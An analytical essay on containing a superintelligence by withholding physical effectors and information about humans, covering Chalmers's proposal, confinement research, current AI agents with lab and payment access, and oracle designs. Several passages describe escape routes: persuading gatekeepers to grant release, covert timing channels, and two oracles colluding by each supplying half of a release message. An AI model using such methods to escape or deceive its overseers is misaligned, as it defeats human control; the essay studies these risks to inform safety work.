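# Keeping a superintelligence benign by limiting its physical effectors and its information about humans

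## The proposal and its six premises

A machine far more intelligent than any human could do great harm if its aims conflicted with ours, and no known method guarantees its aims in advance. One family of proposals would make such a machine safe by controlling its circumstances. Its builders would give it no robot body, machinery or network connection, so that it could do nothing physical to anyone. They would let it learn as little as possible about humans, so that it could not work out how to talk people into giving it more power. They would watch it, stop it if it proved dangerous, and then try a different one. The best-known version is in *The Singularity* (2010), an article by the philosopher David Chalmers on what happens once machines can design machines more intelligent than themselves.

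Superintelligence here means a system far more capable than the ablest humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. In 1965 the statistician I. J. Good called such a system an "ultraintelligent machine". He thought it would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Chalmers uses a scale with three grades. AI is at least as intelligent as an average human, a stricter use of the term than the everyday one. AI+ is more intelligent than the most intelligent human. AI++, or superintelligence, is at least as far beyond the most intelligent human as that human is beyond a mouse. Chalmers assumes for the sake of argument that intelligence can be measured and compared, as the scale requires. He judges it by behaviour alone, because a machine with superintelligent outputs would transform the world whether or not it was conscious. The grades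 matter for containment because he has some hope of keeping an AI+ contained for a while, but almost none for an AI++.

AI researchers commonly think of an intelligent agent as a system that perceives and acts in some environment (*A survey of research questions for robust and beneficial AI*). A sensor is anything through which the system perceives, such as a camera, a keyboard or a store of documents. An effector is anything through which it changes the world outside itself, such as a motor, a network connection or a printed answer. A printed answer counts because somebody will read it and may act on it. A physical effector moves or alters matter directly, without a person acting on the system's words, so a robot arm qualifies and a printed answer does not. *Superintelligence Cannot be Contained* (Alfonseca, Cebrian and colleagues, 2021) reproduces the philosopher Nick Bostrom's classification,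 which has its own names for restrictions on effectors and information. "Boxing" means limiting a machine's sensors and actuators, and "stunting" means giving it inferior hardware or data.

### Internal and external constraints

Chalmers divides ways of making a machine safe into internal and external constraints. Internal constraints concern the machine's structure, above all its values. External constraints concern its relations with us: what it can do to us, what we tell it, and who may talk to it.

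Chalmers discusses internal constraints at length but does not think they are sufficient. Programmers who write an AI directly may be able to write its values in. If the AI is produced by learning or artificial evolution, they control only the starting state, the algorithm and the process, and the values that emerge may not be the ones they wanted. Good values in one generation of machines may also fail to carry over to the next. A proof that a system and all its successors will stay friendly would remove these worries, but he thinks it optimistic to expect that the first AI will come with one. Even builders who believe they have made a benign machine, one not disposed to do serious harm to humans when given the power to do it, will want to check before they give it that power, and external constraints give them time to do so.

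In a footnote he boils his advice down to seven maxims:

1. Start with human-based AI, made by emulating or enhancing human brains, if that is possible.
2. If it is not, give the AI human-friendly values.
3. Make the first AIs averse to creating successors.
4. "Go slow."
5. Create AI in virtual worlds, that is, in simulated environments inside a computer.
6. "No red pills." The phrase comes from the film *The Matrix*, where swallowing a red pill lets a person out of the simulation. Nothing a system does inside its world should let it out.
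7. "Minimize input." The less that reaches the machine from our world, the less it can learn about us.

Human-based AI, friendly values and the aversion to successors are internal constraints. Going slowly is also internal, at least in Chalmers's version, because he would build the reluctance into the machines. The virtual world, the ban on red pills and the limit on input are external. No maxim mentions motors or robot bodies, because a machine in a virtual world has none, but in section 7 Chalmers also recommends limiting the physical capacities of any machine that does share our environment.

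### From confined programs to confined minds

People wanted to run programs without having to trust them before most of the worry about superintelligence began. In *A Note on the Confinement Problem*, Butler Lampson (1973) considered a customer who gives private data to someone else's program to get a job done. The customer can detect a badly done job from the wrong answers, but will generally see no sign of it if the program secretly passes the data to its owner. Lampson wanted a way to confine an arbitrary program so that it could not leak data, even if confinement stopped the program from working.

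A program that keeps no memory from one run to the next can be confined by forbidding it to call any other program. Lampson named this rule total isolation and judged it "quite impractical". A program on a shared computer depends on the supervisor, roughly what people now call the operating system. The program calls the supervisor to open files, and the supervisor also moves the program's data and divides up the processor's time without an explicit request. Any of these interactions can carry information to another program, so the rule would have to forbid them all, and the program could then do little useful work.

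He sorted the possible leaks into three kinds: storage that another program can read later, legitimate channels such as the bill for the service, and covert channels, which were never meant for communication. He argued that a trustworthy supervisor could block them one by one, but conceded that there was unlikely to be a rigorous way of finding every channel in a system "of even moderate complexity". Where blocking a covert channel took too many resources, he would settle for limiting how much could pass through it. Computer scientists still work from his three-page paper. *A Note on the Strategic Confinement Problem* (2026) restates the problem for AI agents that learn and act strategically.

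Lampson wanted to protect a customer's data from a program that was not clever. In *Controlling Super-Intelligent Machines*, Peter Turney (1991) asked what one would do with a program cleverer than its users. In this short survey for the Canadian Artificial Intelligence Association, he considered threats of destruction, Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, legal caps on intelligence, reward and punishment, programmed emotions, ethical training and fusion with a human brain, and found a difficulty with nearly all of them. Two of the measures he discussed anticipate the containment proposal. One is to restrict the machine's access to other hardware, and the other, from a story by Gregory Benford, is to erase its memory after every job so that it never learns enough to be dangerous to people. Turney objected that an AI approaching such limits would naturally try to evade them.

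Turney closed with an existing system, Homer, which Steven Vere and Timothy Bickmore described in 1990. Homer was a rudimentary agent that understood some English, made plans and remembered what had happened to it. It commanded a robot submarine in a simulated sea, where it could take photographs, refuel, pick things up and shoot. Its makers included shooting to test Asimov's first law, which forbids a robot to injure a human being, and Homer would fire at a mine or a shark but not at a person. Turney wrote that presumably nobody would release Homer into the real world without good evidence that it obeyed that law. In Chalmers's plan, too, people would first observe the system in a harmless setting and then decide whether to release it.

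Two years after Turney, the mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge (1993) called confinement "intrinsically impractical" in *The Coming Technological Singularity*. He was answering Eric Drexler, a writer on nanotechnology, who had argued that rules or physical barriers would let people safely examine and use the results of superhuman machines. Vinge asked his readers to imagine themselves locked in their own house, with only limited data access to their masters outside, who think a million times more slowly. The prisoner has nearly two years to think for every minute that passes for the masters. Vinge had little doubt that, over some years of his own time, the prisoner would come up with "helpful advice" that happened to set him free. He also thought that any rules built into a machine's mind that were strict enough to be safe would make it clearly less able than an unrestricted rival, and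 that competition would favour the rival.

The prisoner is an ordinary person with a great deal of time, a kind of advantage Vinge called "weak superhumanity". Strong superhumanity would be a different quality of mind. Vinge remarked that a dog's brain running at enormous speed might never arrive at a single human insight. The thought experiment therefore probably understates what a superintelligence could do. But the prisoner is also human, as Vinge's readers would take the masters to be, so he knows from the start what advice they would find helpful. A machine that had never met a human or read a human sentence would lack that advantage, and Chalmers's maxim about minimizing input aims to keep the machine from gaining it.

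Roman Yampolskiy's *Leakproofing the singularity* (2012) combined the computer-security and philosophical lines of work. It defined the AI confinement problem as the challenge of keeping an artificially intelligent entity in an environment from which it cannot exchange information with the outside, through legitimate or covert channels, unless the authority in charge of the confinement permits it. Unlike Lampson's problem, this definition covers information moving in both directions, and it fits Chalmers's idea of a leakproof arrangement, in which nothing enters or leaves the machine's environment without permission. The exception for permitted exchanges is essential because, as *On Formally Undecidable Traits of Intelligent Machines* (2024) points out, every fact about the real world would be classified for a completely contained machine, so it could not help with any real problem.

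Yampolskiy had modest hopes for confinement. He meant his protocol to delay harm while people benefited from the machine, and his later essay, *The AI containment problem*, calls long-term, secure confinement unlikely. He would never release the machine, even given reason to think it benign. Chalmers doubts this policy in *The Singularity: A Reply* (2012), because somebody will probably build an unconfined AI+ sooner or later and it would be better if a benign one got out first. He therefore treats confinement as closer to a temporary precaution.

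### The argument

None of these writers sets out the case for containment in numbered steps. Assembled from its parts, it has six premises:

1. A machine can harm us only through effects that cross from its world to ours.
2. Its builders can close the physical crossings.
3. What remains is the machine's influence on the people who observe it, and the builders can keep this influence narrow.
4. To steer people, the machine needs information about them.
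5. The builders can withhold that information.
6. If a machine proves unsafe, the builders can stop it and try another.

The conclusion is that people can keep a superintelligence from doing serious harm for as long as they need to find, or make, a benign one. Each "can" refers to what determined builders could achieve. Chalmers mostly sets aside whether their rivals would leave them enough time, although he grants that financial, intellectual or military competition may push people to ignore such constraints.

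Premise 1 is that nothing inside the machine, including its plans, hurts anyone until it changes something outside. This covers every kind of effect, from a moving arm to a line of text or a pattern on an observer's screen. If the premise is true, engineers can treat safety as a question about the machine's boundary, which they can study without understanding the mind inside.

Premise 2 is that the builders can find all the physical effectors and either leave them out or disable them. These include a robot body and any network connection to factories, laboratories or vehicles that carry out instructions with no person in between. The machine will still draw electricity and give off heat, but the premise requires only that such effects do no serious harm and don't let the machine control matter elsewhere.

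The machine's remaining way to affect the world is through people. It is useless unless someone observes it, and observing it may change what that person believes or does. The most important observers are the gatekeepers, who can give the machine more access to the world. Premise 3 is that the builders can keep the machine's influence on all observers small, for instance by showing its output to few people or by permitting only certain kinds of output. An oracle, a machine that is only allowed to answer questions, is one such design. This resembles Lampson's fallback of limiting a leak that cannot be stopped altogether. He estimated that a bill in a suitably restricted form could leak no more than a few bits or tens of bits. But Lampson was measuring how much secret information got out, and the danger here is what people do after reading the output.

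Premise 4 concerns what enters the machine rather than what leaves it. Steering people here means choosing words or actions for the effect they will have on them. The premise is that this requires evidence of what people want, fear and believe, and of how they decide. With that evidence, a system can form a human model, a part of itself that predicts what people think, want or will do. Without it, the premise implies, intelligence is not enough, just as a brilliant codebreaker cannot read a message she has never intercepted. The premise matters to the argument because Chalmers's main worry about his own proposal is that a superintelligence would use its grasp of human psychology to persuade us to release it.

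Information containment means keeping facts about humans, their psychology and their world from reaching the machine. Chalmers's strict version allows no conversation with the machine and no human texts, and it asks for as few quirks of design as possible, since designers leave traces of themselves in what they make. Premise 5 therefore has to cover what the machine could infer as well as what anyone tells it. This defence depends on premise 4, because withholding information would protect nobody if the machine could steer people while knowing nothing about them.

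Premise 6 is that the builders need not get the machine's values right at the first attempt if they can set a bad machine aside and begin again. Chalmers, for example, would leave undesirable systems in isolation while work continues on others. For this to work, the builders must be able to tell an unsafe machine from a safe one before it does anything irreversible, and they must still have the power to stop it. The next machine must also have a fair chance of being better than the last.

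## Limiting what the machine can physically do

Chalmers worries that a machine sharing our physical environment may compete with humans for common resources such as space and energy, and that it can injure people by acting on their bodies. He thinks builders could perhaps reduce these risks by limiting the machine's physical capacities and carefully constraining its resource needs.

Weak motors, a short reach or no body at all will limit the injury a machine can do directly, but they do little to stop it competing with humans for resources. A data centre with no robotic arms still uses power and land, and the machine does not have to seize either, because people who value its output will provide them. Chalmers therefore needs a separate limit on the resources the machine requires.

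He means to withhold effectors only at first. If the early systems turn out well, he would allow them limited communication and later connect them to "embodied processes within our world". He suspects that many of the benefits of a machine more intelligent than any human would come from its access to the Internet and to physical effectors. Premise 2, that the builders can close the physical crossings, therefore has to hold only while people are still finding out what they have built.

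### The mind and its tools

Premise 1 was that a machine can harm us only through effects that cross from its world to ours. The physician John Sotos (2021), in *On the Unimportance of Superintelligence*, defends much the same idea with a medical comparison. He distinguishes a central system, which has some degree of intelligence, from the peripheral systems it uses as effectors to alter the world. Stalin's brain was a central system, and the Soviet security apparatus was one of its peripherals. A central system with no peripherals resembles a locked-in patient, who is awake but cannot move or speak. Sotos argues that such a system cannot affect human lives, however brilliant or malicious it is. As in premise 2, he sets aside the power the system consumes and the waste it produces.

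Sotos counts words as a peripheral system because they can alter the physical world, as Thomas Paine's pamphlet *Common Sense* did when it helped to start the American Revolution, and because losing most of one's speech is part of locked-in syndrome. The comparison with locked-in patients can be taken further than he takes it. Many of them can still blink or move their eyes, and some have dictated long texts that way, one letter at a time, so a very narrow channel slows communication without stopping it.

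With effectors defined this widely, premise 1 is close to a truism. A counterexample would require a machine to do harm with no output at all, and the candidates are weak. News that a rival had built a superintelligence might lead a government to act rashly even if the machine sat in a sealed vault, but then people would be reacting to what other people had done. A hospital that relied on a machine's advice would suffer if the advice stopped, but the hospital would already have connected the machine to its patients. The drawback of such a wide definition is that a great many things count as crossings, and the builders have to deal with every one of them.

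Sotos concludes that safety work should assume the worst about the central system and concentrate on what the peripherals can do. An asteroid can cause an extinction without any intelligence. Stalin was not superintelligent, but his security apparatus enabled him to kill a million people in two years without a war, which he could not have done in Switzerland. Bostrom holds that a superintelligence would foresee and evade every defence. Sotos answers that intelligence alone does not create physical objects. If a plan needs radio transmitters every thousand feet across the world, the machine has to wait for them, and people can interfere in the meantime. He therefore calls limiting the machine's tools a wise strategy.

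He also tries to calculate how much danger a superintelligence would add. Suppose that N people or machines, acting independently, are able to end civilization, and that each has the same probability P of doing so in any year. The median time until one of them does it is

ln 0.5 / (N × ln(1 − P)) years.

If 3,000 people have the means to end civilization, and each has a one-in-a-million chance of doing so in any year, the median time until civilization ends is 231 years. Adding one more actor with the same probability, human or machine, shortens it by 28 days, which is what Sotos means by the unimportance of superintelligence. But he also considers a much more dangerous machine, with a 5% chance of ending civilization each year, and equates it with 50,000 additional people. Adding it cuts the median to about 13 years, so a machine like that would be important. Sotos replies that 50,000 people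 with the means to end civilization are a nearer and likelier prospect than such a machine. He may be right, but he stipulated the probabilities, and he treats the machine as a separate actor when it might also help many of the people already counted. His practical advice doesn't depend on the arithmetic, because safer peripherals would help against both dangerous people and dangerous machines.

### From a signal light to a robot

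Effectors differ in how many human actions it takes for the machine's output to cause harm. The table lists them roughly from weakest to strongest.

| Effector | Harm that needs no further human act | What still needs a person |
|---|---|---|
| A yes-or-no light | Almost none | Someone must treat the light as an answer and act on it |
| Text | Distress or a false belief in the reader | The reader must make, buy, repeat or permit something |
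| Code that others run | None before it runs; afterwards, whatever the host computer can do | Someone must start it, perhaps only once |
| Network access | Damage to data, to services and to any machinery that people have put online | Work on anything that is not online |
| Money and hired people | Financial loss and disturbed markets | Each hired person must do the job, though not necessarily understand it |
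| Laboratory equipment | Dangerous substances, fires, injury to anyone close by | Someone must stock the supplies, take the product away and use it |
| Robots | Injury and damage anywhere within their reach and strength | Power, repairs and spare parts, unless other robots provide them |

The order is only approximate. A robot arm bolted to a bench may be less dangerous than a network connection, because many of the systems that produce and move food, water and energy are, as Sotos points out, on the Internet without safeguards like those around nuclear weapons. Premise 2 covers only part of the table, since it applies to physical effectors such as robots, laboratory equipment and network connections that reach machinery. A light, a page of text and a hired worker fall under premise 3, which concerns the machine's influence on people. Code falls partly under each, because a person has to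 start it but no one has to check what it does after that.

Suppose a company asks a machine to design a drug for a liver disease, and the machine can act only by turning on a light. The company's chemists propose compounds one at a time, and the machine turns on the light for yes. It can choose only among molecules that people have already thought of, although a long series of answers can convey much more information than a single one. A false yes wastes money, and a dangerous compound would still have to get past the chemists who make it and the trials that test it.

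If the machine can output text, it can write out the structure of a molecule and a recipe for making it, and the molecule may be one that no chemist had considered. The chemists may not be able to tell whether the recipe is safe by reading it. Sotos notes that software for predicting a drug's side effects also contains the knowledge needed to cause them, so competence at the task is no evidence of good intentions. The chemists still make the compound themselves, however, and their tests of it do not depend on the machine.

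Letting the machine write code weakens that independence. If it writes the program that analyses the safety tests, a chemist starts the program once and it carries out thousands of steps that nobody reads, so one of the checks on the machine is now the machine's own work. With network access it can search the literature, send a design to an outside laboratory, and write to people who do not know what they are dealing with, so its supervisors are no longer the only ones who see its output. With money it can order the compound from a manufacturer, whose staff handle the substance but see only a purchase order and may not know what it is for or that a machine designed it. At this grade the machine still needs people to do the physical work, but none of them has to understand the whole job.

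A machine that controls laboratory equipment can mix a substance it has designed, measure the result and revise the design by itself, so it could produce something toxic before anyone checked it. People would still fill the reagent bottles, carry the product out of the lab and give it to a patient. Robots could take over those jobs too, and a mobile robot could injure a bystander directly.

Clinical trials run by people protect patients from a dangerous drug, whatever grade of access the machine has, but they don't prevent harm the machine does in the laboratory or over the network while developing it. A company that wanted most of the benefit for the least risk would probably limit the machine to text and accept slower work.

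### People as effectors, and outputs nobody planned

The hardest case for premise 2 is people who carry out instructions. Sotos discusses Bostrom's scenario in which a superintelligence recruits or tricks people into obtaining its supplies and doing its physical work. Engineers could not find such an effector by inspecting the machine. The division between premises 2 and 3 treats accomplices as people under the machine's influence, which assumes that they make decisions. A technician who follows every instruction on her screen, at the speed it specifies, uses no judgement. For safety purposes she is closer to a robot arm than to a gatekeeper. She becomes a barrier again if she knows enough to notice that something is wrong and can refuse without losing her job, unless the machine can persuade her to continue.

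Equipment can also emit signals that its designers did not intend. *A Model of Pathways to Artificial Superintelligence Catastrophe* (Barrett and Baum, 2016) includes unanticipated ways of interacting with the outside world among the possible causes of an escape.

Nobody can be sure of having closed every crossing, but confinement as Barrett and Baum define it does not require that. They use the term for restrictions, built into an AI's hardware or software, that limit its ability to affect the rest of the world so that it does not gain a "decisive strategic advantage", Bostrom's phrase for a lead large enough to allow complete world domination. Under this definition, a small leak or a single injury is not a failure of confinement unless it enables domination. Premise 2 is more demanding, since far less than domination can be serious harm, but it can still hold if an overlooked crossing carries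 almost nothing.

Barrett and Baum also suggest a limit to what physical restrictions can achieve. If people could enhance their own abilities enough to keep up with a self-improving machine, they might find it easier to contain a machine that improves by building faster hardware than one that improves its software, because making hardware takes physical equipment and people can control access to it. A machine that only rewrites its own code needs no factory, so limiting what an AI+ can physically do would not by itself keep it from becoming an AI++.

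### Could a mind without effectors become superintelligent?

The containment argument assumes that a machine could be superintelligent with almost no means of acting on the world. Francis Heylighen, a cyberneticist who wrote one of the commentaries on Chalmers's article, disagreed. He argued that intelligence is more than information processing and depends on embodiment, so a mind without rich sensors and effectors would not become superintelligent. He added that values need a rich environment, and that a lack of values might make an intelligence explosion level off.

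If Heylighen is right, builders who withhold effectors are safe because they never get a superintelligence, which means they don't get its benefits either. Chalmers replied that insofar as embodiment is crucial, builders can supply it. His argument for superintelligence applies equally to an AI in a robotic body surrounded by other intelligent systems. Builders could also simulate the physical and cultural environment along with the brain, though this takes more computing power. He thought the point about values raised no difficulty for an AI with a rich environment.

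Chalmers's reply answers the objection to superintelligence better than it helps with containment. A robotic body would restore the effectors that premise 2 removes. Only his other option, simulation, suits a cautious builder, because simulated hands don't move anything outside the computer.

Recent systems give some support to both men. OpenAI's *GPT‑5 lowers the cost of cell-free protein synthesis* (2026) contrasts biology, where progress requires laboratory work, with mathematics and physics, where AI has advanced rapidly and people can often evaluate ideas without physical experiments. Anthropic says that its Claude models learn about the physical world through text and images, and that their spatial and physical reasoning still needs expert oversight. When protein samples foamed in a test at the biotechnology company Genentech, researchers had to guide Claude to recognize the resulting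 errors as physical failures rather than software bugs.

Google researchers found that running real experiments can correct such errors. *设计、实验、纠错全部自己来*, by the Chinese science journalist 张 (2026), describes their system of AI agents, which designs molecules, has a liquid-handling robot test them and revises the designs. In one screening run, the system picked out a molecule that looked better than the others, but a control experiment showed that the molecule did not really recognise its target. The system changed its design rules, and the next round went better.

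So effectors seem to make a machine more capable in fields where only an experiment can settle the question, but Heylighen needs a stronger claim. A system that excelled at mathematics and programming but was bad at working with proteins could still do a great deal of damage over a network, and it might improve with proteins once it had a laboratory to learn in. The same evidence gives builders a practical reason to connect their machines early, which would violate premise 2.

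### What AI systems can act through in late 2026

Nobody has built a superintelligence in Chalmers's sense, but developers have given their current systems effectors of every grade.

AI agents commonly have network access. They do a growing share of web browsing, according to PYMNTS's *Cloudflare Gives AI Agents a Browser of Their Own* (2026), and in November the Internet company Cloudflare introduced Kitesurf, a browser built only for them. Anthropic reports that many developers already use its programming agent, Claude Code, to work with individual pieces of physical equipment.

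AI agents are also gaining the ability to spend money. In June, Hale (2026) reported in *OpenAI agents will soon be able to make Visa payments for you* that a deal would build Visa payments into OpenAI's products so that its agents could make purchases. PYMNTS's *Big Tech Pushes AI Into Spending, Shopping and Trading* (2026) reports that at the end of November Google was adding its Wallet to a personal AI feature, and Meta and Microsoft were testing agents that shop and trade.

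The clearest case of a model with laboratory equipment is OpenAI's work with the biotechnology company Ginkgo Bioworks, published in February 2026. The companies connected GPT-5 to Ginkgo's automated laboratory to work on cell-free protein synthesis, a way of making proteins without living cells. The model designed the experiments and interpreted the data, while machines handled the liquids, incubated the samples and measured their fluorescence. The combined system also generated new hypotheses from one round to the next. *Using a GPT-5-driven autonomous lab to optimize the cost and titer* reports that the cost per gram of protein fell by 40% relative to the state of the art and that the yield per litre rose by 27%.

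R&D World puts the total at 36,000 experiments in six months, or about 200 a day, with minimal human intervention. A scientist working eight hours a day without a day off would have had less than two and a half minutes to approve each one. In practice, she would have to approve them in large batches and would know less about each. The drug company in the example would face the same trade-off at the laboratory grade.

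On 27 August 2026, Anthropic opened a research preview of the Model Hardware Standard, a common way for AI agents to operate many kinds of physical device. It began developing the standard with the Janelia Research Campus of the Howard Hughes Medical Institute. Fortune (2026) called it the company's first foray into physical AI. The standard gives each device a driver, software that accepts simple commands such as "get temperature" and "set temperature". The driver also produces a file that lists what the device can measure, what the agent can adjust and which safety limits apply, so an agent can operate a device it has never used before. The agent can also write a script that runs the equipment faster than it could by reasoning through each step. Anthropic says that connecting a laboratory's hardware used to take weeks or months and now takes hours or minutes.

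Anthropic's partners have used the standard for quite different jobs. At Carnegie Mellon University, an agent coordinated a liquid handler, a plate reader, a robotic arm and cameras to measure how a substance's effect changes with its dose, a routine step in drug discovery. This took about a third as long as before. At QuEra, which builds quantum computers, an agent developed a controller that returns a laser to its required frequency 99.3% of the time without human help. Doosan Robotics is testing the standard on its robotic arms, and Universal Robots plans to support it. Amazon's cloud division is adding it to Strands Robots, software that, according to its developers at Strands Agents, lets agents read from and act on many devices at once over a network.

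In *Accelerating Scientific Research with Gemini in the Real-World*, Schmidgall and colleagues (2026) connected a Google AI research assistant to a partly automated reactor that grows thin layers of material from vapour. The setup produced a layered material resembling the one they wanted, but they have not yet confirmed its atomic structure.

People still work in these laboratories. 张 describes a molecule-designing system that Google calls a research prototype, and Google's scientists still review the sequences, check the plans and supervise the robot. The system also keeps a digital copy of the workbench and checks each instruction for faults, such as a collision or a mismatched container, before the robot moves. These checks, and the safety limits in Anthropic's drivers, are well suited to catching mistakes. They offer less protection against a capable planner that intends harm, because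 a series of individually permissible steps can still produce a dangerous result.

### A plan that began with effectors withheld

None of this refutes premise 2, because a company could still train its next machine in a building with no outside connection and attach it to nothing. But Chalmers wanted people to study the machine before they connected it to anything, and the two now happen together. Anthropic's preview is cautious by commercial standards, since it admits a first group of laboratories and manufacturers before the company publishes the standard openly. However, Anthropic will build additional safety evaluations with those partners during the preview, when agents are already operating lasers and robot arms.

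A builder who followed the original order and withheld effectors would be leaving out something that rivals sell. The Ginkgo result gives an idea of the disadvantage, although it does not prove that the model needed a direct connection. People could have carried out the same designs by hand, more slowly and at greater expense, and a contained machine would involve roughly that delay and added expense.

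Sotos wanted a superintelligence to emerge among tools with little potential for misuse, but those surroundings are changing. Anthropic's standard works with any AI model and any device that has a programmable interface. Each manufacturer that adopts it saves a laboratory weeks of work, but also adds one more device that a machine could operate soon after a gatekeeper connected it. A mistaken decision to grant access would therefore matter more than in 2010, when someone would first have had to build each link by hand.

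Owners of the things that machines act on can also set limits. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Knock. Retailers Decide How Wide to Open the Door* (2026) reports that retailers disagree about how far to let shopping agents into their websites, and that Amazon blocks agents from outside the company. Limits set by owners work even when the machine's builders are careless, provided that the owner can recognise an agent. The article also describes growing pressure from shoppers to let the agents in, which gives owners commercial reasons to relax their limits.

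## Machines that may only answer questions

A machine with no physical effectors is useful to its builders only if it gives them some output, and the minimum useful output is an answer. Premise 3, that builders can keep the machine's influence on its observers narrow, therefore looks most plausible for an oracle, which may only answer questions.

Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom made the best-known case for oracles in *Thinking Inside the Box* (2012). A person can decide whether to act on each answer before it has any effect. An oracle could also help people design safe machines that are more active, and *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* (2017) also proposes this use. The precautions considered in the 2012 paper include physically isolating the computer, accepting only text from it, controlling what it can learn, checking one oracle against another,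 and setting tripwires that shut the machine down if it does something forbidden.

They still judged oracles dangerous, because none of these precautions removes the influence of the answers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, summarize the worry that an oracle might feign benevolence, offer bribes, make threats, or give answers whose effects on the world lead indirectly to its release. *Fundamental Impossibility Results in AI Safety* (2026) repeats the 2012 verdict that isolation guarantees little if the machine's aims conflict with its users'. It adds that even a well-meaning oracle would have to favour some users over others, because advice that protects one user may be enough for him to attack another.

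*From AGI to ASI* (2026) describes a question-answering machine in a persistent world as an agent that acts only through text and has less "action-bandwidth" than other agents. The size of the difference depends on what its builders let it say.

### Counting what an answer can carry

A bit is the information needed to choose between two options. If a machine must choose from a list of N permitted answers, each answer carries at most log₂ N bits. With 1,024 permitted answers, an answer carries at most 10 bits, because 2¹⁰ = 1,024, and it can select among at most 1,024 outcomes. This limit holds however intelligent the machine is, because it cannot give an answer that isn't on the list.

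Armstrong and O'Rourke use the term "low-bandwidth oracle" for a machine whose builders restrict the answers it can give. The builders either list the allowed answers, including only those unlikely to lead to the machine's release, or estimate the length of the shortest dangerous message and allow only shorter ones. The most restricted oracle can answer only yes or no. The estimate is hard to make for longer answers because it depends on what a superintelligence could achieve with a few words.

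Limiting the length of each answer does not limit how much information a machine can send over many answers. A hundred 10-bit answers carry 1,000 bits, enough to distinguish about 10³⁰¹ different sequences, so nobody could check in advance that all of them are safe. A page of English has perhaps 3,000 characters and carries very roughly one bit per character, so 300 of these answers could amount to a page of writing.

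The figure of one bit per character goes back to Claude Shannon, who had people guess the next letter of a text. *Semantic Chunking and the Entropy of Natural Language* (2026) gets a similar value using a language model. The figure is only rough, because *Large language models and the entropy of English* (Scheibner, Smith and Bialek, 2025) found that text keeps getting more predictable as the model is given more of the preceding text, up to about 10,000 characters.

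That figure also assumes ordinary English, which a machine need not write. Scheibner and colleagues worked with an alphabet of 93 characters. If a machine may print any string of them, each character can carry about 6.5 bits and the page nearly 20,000. Builders who want a firm cap on the information sent therefore have to count the different messages they permit. They also have to fix when each answer appears, since an answer that may arrive in any of 1,024 seconds can carry another 10 bits through what Lampson would have called a covert channel.

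Armstrong and O'Rourke show how safe answers can add up to a dangerous one. Suppose the builders trust any message of up to 5 bits, but their question has 1,024 possible answers, so the reply needs 10 bits. They might ask one oracle for the first 5 bits and another for the last 5. If they can check the first half, reward the first oracle for it and shut that oracle down before starting the second, neither oracle gains by cooperating with the other. But if they can judge only the complete answer, both oracles would benefit from a combined message that gets them released, and each can supply half of it.

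A single oracle that cares about its reward over many questions could do the same thing by itself. Armstrong and O'Rourke therefore require that it care only about the reward for its next answer. The cap on each answer is an external constraint, but it protects people over a long series of answers only if the machine's motives also meet this condition.

A lower cap makes the machine less useful. Ten bits can shorten a search by a factor of 1,024 at most. For the drug company, that is enough to pick the most promising of 1,024 compounds on the chemists' list. But chemists often put the number of possible drug-like molecules at around 10⁶⁰, and naming one of those takes about 200 bits, or twenty 10-bit answers. Instructions for making it would take more. If the company raises the cap to allow all this, the machine can use the extra bits for any other message to its readers.

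Mathematics offers a partial solution, because a trusted program can check a proof without a person reading it. However long the proof is, the program can report a single bit, that the proof is valid. Mathematicians then know that the theorem is true but not why. *Robust Computer Algebra, Theorem Proving, and Oracle AI* recommends such domain-specific oracles but warns that a larger AI system might exploit their flaws to manipulate the user. Few questions outside mathematics have answers that a program can check so completely.

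### "Impossible, or at least pointless"

Chalmers wrote that a truly leakproof singularity, in which nothing gets out with or without permission, is impossible, "or at least pointless". Observing the machine lets out information that affects the observer, so the system might be leakproof only if nobody observed it, and then it would be pointless.

Both claims are correct, but neither shows that the leak has to be large. A company that learns only which of 1,024 compounds to test has let out 10 bits and still learned something useful. Chalmers's pessimism about superintelligence also depends on his claim that a machine that understands people could work out which communications would get it released. A strict cap on bits helps a great deal if release takes a long conversation, but it is no defence if a single "yes" is enough. In informal games where a human played the machine, the players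 who talked their way out could send far more than 10 bits.

A loose limit on how much a machine may say is risky, and a strict one makes the machine less useful. Some researchers have therefore tried to design a machine that has no incentive to influence the outside world, however much it is allowed to say.

### An oracle that earns reward only when nobody reads it

Armstrong and O'Rourke's counterfactual oracle answers as if nobody would ever see the answer. It works like this:

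1. People ask about a quantity F that an automatic system can measure later, such as a company's profit next year.
2. The machine gives its answer, o.
3. A random device decides whether to hide the answer. This event, called an erasure, is rare.
4. If there is no erasure, the machine shuts down with a reward of zero, and only then do people read the answer.
5. If there is an erasure, nobody ever reads the answer. The automatic system waits, measures F and rewards the machine for accuracy.

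The reward is R = I × S(F, o), where I is 1 in an erasure and 0 otherwise, and S is a scoring rule such as −(F − o)². Given an erasure E, the expected squared error is

Var(F | E) + (𝔼[F | E] − o)².

The machine cannot change the variance, because an erased answer affects nobody. Its best choice is o = 𝔼[F | E], an honest estimate of what will happen if no one reads the answer. An answer meant to persuade someone to release the machine could work only if someone read it, and then the reward is zero.

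Armstrong and O'Rourke tried this with a small neural network that predicted the profits of 26 invented companies. When people could read a prediction, the company made 70% of the profit it would otherwise have made, plus 60% of the predicted figure. A company that would have made 6 and was predicted to make 6 therefore made 7.8. The network's error fell to zero on predictions that were erased before anyone could read them, but not on the others, because it predicted what each company would make if nobody saw the prediction.

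Sometimes people want a prediction of what would happen if nobody read the answer. Someone who asks which disasters lie ahead hopes to prevent them, and so needs to know what will happen without the warning. But the automatic system must be able to score the answer, so asking whether a treatment works is useful only if somebody actually tests the treatment after the answer is erased. People also must not respond to an erasure by asking another oracle the same question, because the first oracle could anticipate this and predict a world in which they read the other oracle's answer.

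Training is also slow, because the machine learns only from erased answers. If one answer in a hundred is erased, getting 500 training examples takes about 50,000 questions. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a variant that erases answers only in the imagined world the machine uses for planning, so people never lose a real answer.

*Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) uses the same kind of question for its proposed "Scientist AI", which explains and predicts but does not act. The paper warns that if the imagined situation contradicts the machine's training data, any probability is as valid as any other. It suggests running a second copy of the system to judge whether revealing the first copy's answer would do harm.

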